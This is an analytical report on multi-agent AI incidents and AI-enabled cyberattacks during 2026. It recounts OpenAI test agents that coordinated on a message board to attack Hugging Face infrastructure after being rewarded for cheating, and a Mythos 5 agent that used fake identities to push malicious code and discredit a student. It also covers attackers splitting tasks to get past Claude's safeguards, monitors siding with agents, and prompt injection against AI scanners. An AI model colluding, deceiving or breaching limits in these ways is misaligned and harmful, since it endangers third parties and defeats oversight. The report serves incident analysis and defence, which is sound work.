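OpenAI partly blames its own training. It reviewed old training runs and found that agents had earned rewards for cheating, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. One agent, for example, had copied a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. In one of the runs that produced the main model, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common as training continued. Unauthorised contact between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents should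 not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised contact grew out of exercises in which agents benefited from working together through an approved tool. The trends fit that explanation, but confirming it would require training a comparable model without those rewards.

No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But the agents probably also worked longer on the unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. These figures therefore can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time. Being stuck also didn't make an attack inevitable, since no more than 6% of the agents joined the board if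 "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000.

Once agents had joined, their peers seem to have influenced them strongly. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that a first intrusion worked, then rose quickly. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

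Most of the agents on the board, however, had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample and may have needed little persuasion. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May acted alone, before the board existed, and five days later another lone agent used somebody else's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the group appears to have amplified a tendency that its members already had. To measure by how much, OpenAI would need to run the same tasks with agents that cannot communicate.

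Reduced safeguards made the attack easier to carry out. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In tests after the incident, giving a model the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even a hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would leave seven, and a single agent made the first intrusion, which hundreds of others built on.

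Missed warnings explain why the behaviour lasted more than two months. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's site, goes further and calls the incident a human failure to control AI agents. It argues that OpenAI should never have let agents with unrelated tasks set up their own channel without triggering an alarm, and that the company had not fully defined the boundaries and acceptable methods.

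The criticism of OpenAI's controls is well founded. Many separate tests used the same credential for the internal service, and when an alarm did go off in June, staff let the agents continue. The criticism of the instructions is weaker, because they told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

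Human failure made the attack possible, but it does not explain why the agents attempted it. Suppose the pump company's purchasing agent broke into a supplier's ordering system. Stricter network limits would prevent a repeat at the pump company, but other customers running the same model with looser limits would remain exposed. WeLiveSecurity accepts that organisations must control their own agents and also prepare for attackers who deliberately remove such controls. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its own part in the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue what their developers intended) as of security.

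### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

On 28 July, while OpenAI was still investigating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and stopped the test responsible within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In ten attempts, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

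Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a false account to try to discredit the student. AISI has found no real-world harm from the actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

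Nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts (21%) included an unauthorised action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, deliberately given the agents open internet access, and not told them to leave real people alone. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise.

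The case is a useful comparison because some of the causes proposed for the OpenAI incident were present and others were weaker or absent. Safeguards were again reduced, and the agents again persisted with a hard task. In some attempts, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules. But in others the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so misbehavior doesn't require an impossible task. The main agent also had no group of peers urging it on.

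Agents did affect one another in a smaller way. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. But only one agent pressed the maintainer, although its false identities would have made it look like several people.

### Anderson's four lessons

In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson drew four lessons from these cases and from GTG-1002, a hacking group's espionage campaign. Anderson relied on a talk that OpenAI had given at the Black Hat security conference earlier in August, and called some of the claims speculative for lack of detail. Those claims can now be checked against the two reports on the OpenAI incident, which came out on the same day as the post.

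#### Safe agents can form an unsafe group

Anderson argues that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or may be able to do something that none of them could do alone. There is good evidence for the second possibility. Agents at OpenAI used discoveries that others had shared, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent would probably have missed. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to send back information after its own run had ended, so another agent had to be there to receive it. The investigators say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. In Anthropic's comparison of coordinated and independent agents, the advantage of coordination shrank once both had searched the same code with the same resources.

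The incident is a weaker example of safe agents forming an unsafe group than GTG-1002, in which each agent received a task that looked harmless. The agents in this incident were not safe individually, since single agents had tried to break out in May. If OpenAI's reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions by looking at one run at a time, checks on individual agents would have caught much of the problem.

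#### Many agents can go wrong at once

Developers often look for a model that pursues a bad goal everywhere. Anderson warns that a model that misbehaves only in certain situations can be just as dangerous if all its copies meet the same situation. The bad behaviour may spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment may trigger it in each agent separately.

At OpenAI, hundreds of agents seem to have joined the attack after reading about it, while others seem to have come up with the same ideas independently. For example, agents created two message boards within five hours of each other, and two agents separately introduced personal mailboxes on the main board about five hours apart. This is strong evidence that copies of a model can go wrong in the same way without consulting one another. It is weaker evidence of how many will, because the participation rate of over 90% covers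 only agents that had already found the board and stayed there. The great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never did.

Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents whose transcripts it read, which gives this advice some support, although nobody tested whether another developer's model would have done better.

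#### Groups of rogue agents tend towards ambitious goals

Anderson offers three reasons to expect this. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to form a group. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread further because the agents that hold them seek more influence. When developers shut such groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones will survive. Anderson admits that the evidence from OpenAI is mixed and expects the effect to grow as models improve.

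The first reason has some support, because agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. But from the first message to the last days of the attack, they had the modest goal of passing a test. Their methods became far more ambitious, going from asking for ideas to trying to control another company's infrastructure. Of the 100 recruits whose motives the investigators sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. An assessor should consider goals and methods separately, since an agent with a trivial goal can still do serious damage if it will use any means to reach it.

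The third reason rests on the return of the message board after the clean-up, but no group survived the clean-up. OpenAI had erased the old messages, and the agent that founded the main new board did not know about the earlier one. Training may have preserved the habit, which would be a different process from the one Anderson describes and would call for a different remedy. The episode was also too short to show what the agents would have tried with another month. Many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down.

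#### Training against one failure can encourage another

Developers want agents that cooperate when asked, don't conspire, and resist manipulation without starting conflicts. Anderson argues that training for one of these qualities can damage another. For example, OpenAI explained the message board by saying that it had trained agents to work together, and they did so even where it had forbidden cooperation.

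In the opposite case, Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, and the model then began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in the vending-machine competition, according to Anderson. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. This is stronger evidence than most of the support for the other lessons, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. But because it left out both kinds of training, it is unclear how much each contributed.

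The OpenAI agents' behavior also shows that cooperation can restrain agents as well as encourage them. The agent that planned to email a researcher decided not to because its peers objected. Training agents to ignore one another might have kept hundreds of them out of the attack, but it would also have removed this restraint.

### Before calling an incident multi-agent

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants incident investigators to answer. They include which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The following questions concern only whether interaction between agents contributed to the incident.

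1. How many agents took part? Accounts and machines are unreliable guides. One Mythos 5 agent posed as several people.
2. Did anything pass between them, and did it change what the receiver did? A count of messages can't answer this. The investigator has to follow a sample of them from the sender to the receiver's next action.
3. Would an agent have done the same alone? Earlier attempts by single agents are good evidence that it might. A rerun without the messages would be better, but the developer may have locked the model away, as OpenAI did.
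4. Could a shared model, task or fault explain why the agents behaved alike? If two of the pump company's agents break into the same supplier's system on the same Friday, they may simply have had the same deadline.
5. Did a person order the attack? The victim's logs may not show this, because the instructions are in the hands of whoever ran the agents.
6. Who selected the records, what period do they cover, and could the agents have altered them?

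An investigator who can answer only the first question can report that several agents were present, but needs evidence that the agents affected one another to call the incident multi-agent. The answers to the third and fourth questions determine how much of the harm to attribute to their interaction.

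## Judging reports of attackers who use teams of agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. When criminals or spies use agents, they give the order, and the dispute is usually over how much of the work the agents then did. The answer affects how many attacks a company like the pump maker should expect. The supply of skilled people limits the number of attacks if each attack needs such a person at every stage, but if agents can do the whole job, the limit depends more on what they cost to run.

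### Grading a claim of autonomy

A claim that "AI carried out the attack" is easier to judge once an assessor divides the attack into stages, such as choosing a target, finding a weakness, breaking in, moving through the victim's systems and taking data. For each stage, the assessor notes whether a person did the work, an agent did it under a person's direction, or an agent did it alone. Often this is unknown, and the assessor should record that. The assessor shouldn't combine the entries into a single score, because an attack in which people broke in and agents sorted the stolen files calls for different defences from one in which agents broke in by themselves.

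The assessor then asks what evidence the reporter has, because some kinds of evidence distinguish an agent's work from a person's much better than others do.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the company that runs the model | What the attackers asked for and what the model did | Events at the victim, and work on other models |
| An investigation at the victim | What the attackers reached and took | Whether a person or an agent was acting |
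| Files from the attackers' own server | How their tools work, and sometimes who the victims were | How often people stepped in |
| The style of the code | That a model probably wrote it | Who found the flaw, and whether anybody used the code |
| A criminal seller's advertisement | That the seller expects demand | Whether the product works |

Even a malicious program that works may never have been used in an attack. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes PromptLock, a piece of AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money). The security firm ESET at first took it for an active threat, but researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, had built it as a prototype. Criminal sellers also exaggerate what their products are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat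 Tracker* describes Xanthorox, an underground service that was advertised as an independent AI model but relied on commercial ones.

An account of an attack should also include the attempts that failed. Agents that try to break into 1,000 companies and succeed at three may do a lot of damage, but the pump company would misjudge its own risk if it read only about the three successes.

Who gains from the claim also matters. An AI developer that exposes an attack shows that it is watchful and its model is powerful. A security company that warns of automated attacks may sell automated defences. These interests don't make a claim false, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against them, such as an admission that a safeguard failed or that a feared kind of attack has not yet appeared.

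### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as it found them. That November it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors them. They targeted about 30 organisations. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among them.

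The law firm Paul, Weiss puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90% in its summary of the report. Anthropic says the model worked at almost every stage: scouting targets, finding and exploiting weaknesses, moving through networks, collecting credentials, and analysing and removing data. A human operator assigned the tasks.

The percentage of work attributed to agents is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. If agents performed 900 of 1,000 actions, they did 90% of the work by that measure, but the 100 actions people performed could include choosing every target and approving every break-in. The figure supports the claim that a few operators could keep a large campaign going, but it doesn't show that the campaign would have continued without them.

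Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers got into roughly one target in six, though there may have been other intrusions it could not confirm. Without a similar campaign run by people to compare it with, we cannot tell whether the agents made success more likely or only made the attempts cheaper.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which is human work that a count of actions would understate. Anthropic regards Claude's errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

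Some outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attackers. They also objected that the group had relied on well-known tools. The missing indicators are the more serious problem, because without them outsiders can do little to confirm who was behind the campaign. The use of well-known tools is compatible with Anthropic's main claim that the campaign needed little human labour.

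Anthropic stood to gain from the publicity, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and split the work among several agents so that each part looked harmless. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on these tactics, since it could read the attackers' requests to its model. Anderson treats the attack as a clear case of safe agents forming an unsafe group, and cites research by Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring each agent separately fails when work is divided this way.

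Splitting the work among agents helped the attackers get past Anthropic's safeguards. The 30 target organisations faced a fairly conventional intrusion, and they might not have been able to tell from their own records whether one agent or twenty carried it out.

### Google's reports from February to September

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI. The group draws on records of misuse of Google's Gemini model and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response unit. Because the same team writes each report, readers can see how its assessment changed during 2026.

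The February report covered the last quarter of 2025. State-backed groups were using Gemini to research targets, translate, write code and draft phishing messages, which trick people into giving away access. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. It had found a tool advertised for creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that anybody was using such abilities in real attacks. This is surprising because Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 three months earlier. One likely reason is that Google can read what attackers ask Gemini but not what they ask Claude.

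In May Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed somebody had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Criminals had planned to use this one on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them. The flaw let an intruder skip the second login check on a popular administration tool, but only if the intruder had a valid username and password.

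Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* expresses "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had long explanatory notes, a severity score that a model had apparently made up, and a tidy textbook style. Google also argued that language models are good at spotting this type of flaw, in which a developer has built in a mistaken assumption about what to trust. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

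Outsiders can't easily check the inference because Google shared limited information about the attackers and their target, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In The Signal's *Google* (2026), Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that other zero-days developed with AI were probably out there and that there were "good reasons" for withholding more. Google may well have such reasons, but readers have to take its judgment on trust. By September, some coverage had dropped Google's caution. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) called the May exploit the first "confirmed" case.

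Google's May report also described a suspected China-linked attacker that used a multi-agent security-testing framework against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The framework automatically searched for weaknesses and checked what it found. Google described no successful break-in, so the case is evidence that attackers had adopted such tools, but not that the tools had worked.

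#### Six hours of credential theft

The September report covered the second quarter of 2026 and described a much more productive campaign. According to SiliconANGLE, an attacker who probably wanted money used a multi-agent framework to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the framework there from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents followed prepared playbooks to scan for and collect credentials. They also fixed errors and switched network addresses without an operator.

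The six hours seem to cover the scanning and theft but not the initial break-in or the writing of the playbooks. A conventional program can also collect thousands of passwords quickly if everything goes as its author expected. The agents' clearest contribution was to keep going when something went wrong, which would otherwise have required a person.

Google said it still had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. Google sells protection against such attacks, so this statement is more credible than a warning would have been. An alleged China-linked espionage group had used Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but the group only tried to build it and did not succeed.

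Cybersecurity Dive quotes Hultquist's advice to assume that all attackers now use AI "in some capacity". This is sensible for planning, but it can't be used as evidence of autonomy, because "in some capacity" covers a spy who translates an email with AI as well as a team of agents that breaks into a network.

The evidence may also become less complete. Google suspects that UNC6508, another group with alleged links to China, ran openly available models inside cloud systems that it had broken into. The providers of commercial models could not see requests to those models. If more attackers do this, the records of companies like Google and Anthropic will cover a shrinking share of attacks, and a fall in reported misuse could mean only that attackers have switched to models that these companies cannot monitor.

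### The November claim of an attack without humans

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named "exploit_agent". The system links several agents, running on both commercial and locally hosted models, and watches for security updates to widely used software. When an update appears, it infers which flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and launches it without human approval.

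Google found Russian comments in the code and, on a server, victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. It did not name a group or a government. Code and server data like these are better evidence than the style of a single program, because they show how the parts of the system fit together and whom it was attacking. The comments are weaker evidence of who ran it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that they suggest a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

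"Without a human" describes the period when the system was running. People still had to build it and connect it to AI models, and one of the Russian comments told a user where to enter the access keys. Google rated the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google*). Elsewhere in its announcement, Google described attacks "all without human involvement". The two statements are compatible if the operator sets up the system and then leaves it alone, but each on its own gives a different impression of the threat.

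Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more carefully, telling Information Age that it could go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step". Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, made the stronger claim that attackers had used the automation to gain unauthorised access to organisations.

The table compares the November case with the two earlier campaigns in which agents did most of the work.

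| | GTG-1002 | Credential theft | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | People assigned the tasks | The attacker set up the agents and their playbooks | People built the system and gave it access to models |
| Breaking in | Mostly agents | The attacker made the first break-in before the agents started | Agents alone |
| After the break-in | Mostly agents | Agents alone, following playbooks | Scripts were available, but how far agents directed them is unclear |
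| Main evidence | Anthropic's records of its own model | Mandiant's investigation | Files on the attackers' server |
| Reported result | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Thousands of credentials | Data from French websites |

On this comparison, the November system removed people from the stage that had usually needed the most skill, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Its task was easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the software's maker had already found this one and published the repair. Defenders can also protect themselves simply by installing the update before the agents finish.

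Google draws a different lesson in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which presents the threat together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to counter it. Hultquist says that organisations must "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. But Mancini reports that Hultquist said in the same statement that the attacks use no groundbreaking methods and exploit unfixed problems. Otto adds that the tools are fast but not stealthy, and leave plenty of traces. These details do less to sell an AI product, and they suggest that the pump company could reduce much of the risk by installing updates quickly and watching its logs.

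Other attacks in the November report also involved ordinary software. In August, attackers used language models to test known flaws, draw up lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Openly available attack frameworks were also used against a US aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

#### Exploits that did not work

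Attempts can far outnumber successes. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released fixes for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Google found that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

Two days later, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reported a surge in attempted attacks, but dozens of experts said none had succeeded. Most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack, then withdrawn the claim because it had seen only failed attempts.

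The experts were right to correct the early reports, but their reassurance did not last. On 27 October, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the US government's cyber security agency and outside researchers had confirmed real break-ins. An assessment that classified the flaws as "AI-generated noise" on 23 October would have been out of date within four days. A claim about an attack in progress therefore needs to give its date and distinguish attempts from successes.

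### What the zero-day counts show

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures appear alongside the warnings about agents, but that does not show that AI caused the increase.

The increase itself looks real. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and thought the numbers were stabilising. If there were 11 a month from January to July 2026, August's 22 brought the total to 99, almost as many as in all of 2023, the record year. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the August figure. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, fewer than one month in 400 would bring 22 or more. They aren't fully independent, though, since one group may use several flaws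 in the same campaign.

The counts depend on how many attacks are detected as well as how many occur. SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026) notes that Google counts only what it has tracked and may revise its figures as past incidents are discovered. If defenders use AI to search their logs, they may find attacks they would once have missed, and the count would rise even if attackers did nothing new. A late discovery could also change how August compares with earlier months.

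A count of flaws also doesn't show how attackers found them. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an unofficial March post by a Google author, noted that intruders on Google's cloud service had begun to get in through software flaws more often than through weak passwords. The author expected some readers to attribute the change to AI, but warned that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

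The zero-day count would also miss attacks by exploit_agent, the system at the centre of Google's November report. It attacks flaws after the software's makers have published a fix, so those flaws are not zero-days unless somebody exploited them earlier. The count could therefore stay flat while AI makes attacks much faster and more numerous, or rise because of a skilled human team that uses no AI.

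To connect the 22 flaws to AI, Google would need to sort them by how the attackers found them and show that the increase came mainly from cases with signs that a model was involved. It would be useful to track the delay between a patch and the first successful attack over several years. If agents are as fast as Google believes, that delay should shrink even in months when the number of zero-days does not rise.

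### Attacks on other people's agents

In all these campaigns, operated agents attacked websites, cloud accounts, login systems and other ordinary software. The attacks did not depend on the victims having agents of their own. The pump company therefore can't use these cases to estimate how likely a criminal is to send a doctored quotation through its purchasing agent to its payment agent.

The closest case in Google's reports involves UNC6780, a criminal group also known as TeamPCP. In March 2026 it tampered with LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models. SiliconANGLE reports that the group has since published malicious copies of servers that supply tools to agents, and inserted harmful code into repositories that AI coding assistants copy. One of its programs steals credentials and hides its files in folders that AI tools normally use.

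These are real attacks on the components companies use to build agent systems, and they fit the supply-chain position in a threat model. But a malicious component can steal a password from a company with one agent as easily as from a company with ten. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into the wider network, where they could steal data or demand a ransom, but it did not describe one agent passing the attack to another.

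Some of the malicious software in the September report contained text about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI security scanner refuse to examine the file and so miss the harmful code. This is prompt injection against a defender's AI system, but it involves a single scanner, and Google inferred the purpose from the text itself. Criminals have also stolen companies' AI models and computing power, but in those cases AI was the target rather than the means of attack.

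None of these public cases shows criminals using one of a victim's agents to misdirect another. The flaw in Google's own repository came close, but a researcher showed the attack passing from one agent to another only in a simulated copy. Criminals may have little reason to try this while unpatched websites and stolen passwords work well enough. Or they may have done it unnoticed, since such an attack can leave normal-looking logs.

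A convincing case would need records from both agents in the handover, showing that outside content influenced the first agent, that its message changed what the second agent did, and that the second agent used a permission the first did not have. The pump company could produce these records only if it already stored the origin of each request with the resulting payment. A company that logs only payments could suffer the first attack of this kind and report it as a mistake by its payment agent.

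## Comparing expert assessments of AI-enabled cyber operations

The pump company can't learn from reports of single campaigns how common such attacks will become. For that it needs experts who assess AI and hacking as a whole, and they can seem to contradict one another. In February 2026 an international group of researchers concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out a long attack without human help. In December a British government institute announced that a model had broken into a well-protected practice network in all twelve attempts. To compare such statements, an assessor can ask which attackers each one covers, how much the agents do alone, how soon the threat is expected, whether attackers or defenders gain, what evidence supports the statement, and how confident the experts are.

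### Four assessments on common scales

The February conclusion comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations, but left open whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* quotes them describing at least one incident in which people intervened only at critical decisions, and noting that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

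The newest threat assessment from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, makes forecasts to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. The agency's chief also considers AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure likely by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

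The other two assessments measure what models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the December test. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | NCSC | AISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
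| Date | February 2026 | September to December 2026 | December 2026 | June 2026 |
| Attackers | Criminals and state-backed groups | Criminals and state-linked groups | None; a test of models | None; a review of tests and flaw counts |
| Autonomy | People still needed for long attacks | Attackers use agent software; how far people steer it is unclear | No human help during the test | Models build an attack, usually on a known flaw |
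| How soon | Already happening, with human help | Rising since September; attacks on infrastructure likely by 2028 | Now, with safeguards off | Now, about seven months ahead of trend |
| Who gains | Uncertain | Attackers, in the near term | Not measured | Depends on faster repairs |
| Evidence | Published research and known incidents | Secret and open sources, reports from victims | Repeated runs on one simulated network | About fifteen benchmarks, flaw counts from 21 organisations |
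| Confidence | Strong on use, weak on overall effect | "Likely" or "highly likely" | Every completed run succeeded, on one network | 90% interval of 3 to 13 months ahead |
| Agents attacking agents | Mostly treats AI as the attacker's tool | Counts AI systems among the targets | Not tested | Not tested |

The entries on confidence can't be combined because they measure different things. "Likely" is the probability of an event, AISI's result is how often a model succeeded, and Epoch AI's interval is the uncertainty in a measurement. For example, a model could solve a practice network every time even if a serious attack on a power station by 2028 were only 60% likely.

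### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Its two older ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, imitate small networks without active defences, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

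Zero Energy is much harder. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months. It represents the network of a fictional firm with valuable research, follows many recommended security practices, and contains no deliberately planted weak path. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives these results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
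|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists the failures that Bengio's group had described in February: agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and could not recover from simple errors. That was a fair summary of earlier research, but it no longer holds for the strongest models, at least on a network like this one.

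Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave the true success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. The bigger uncertainty is how closely Zero Energy resembles a real company. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an article on a small trade site, lists the limits that AISI acknowledged. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The test therefore can't show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do lasting harm.

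These limits matter less when the victim has nobody to act on an alarm. A bank has people watching its network day and night. But if the pump company has nobody on duty from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, an attacker has 62 hours, which is enough for the median run of either successful model.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), as quoted by KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those without basic protections. The statement is useful as a warning, but "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%, which is too vague for an insurer to use in calculations.

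#### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also gives models separate hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

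Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both rates. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years, but Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more about seven months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. There were only six such tasks, though, and AISI had timed people on few of them. It couldn't say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. To compare old and new models, it had also limited how much text they could process on each task, which understated what the newer ones could do.

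#### When the ability reaches everyone

AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI's ordinary customers don't get that version, so the test overstates what a criminal could do with the public product. The test is a better guide to what will happen once models that anyone can download become as capable, because users can remove the safeguards from those models and developers can't recall the models.

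In July, AISI put the delay for downloadable models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The strongest downloadable model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a February model on the separate tasks but only a model from the previous November on the ranges. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the delay had stayed roughly the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, did about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, though neither model solved AISI's hardest range.

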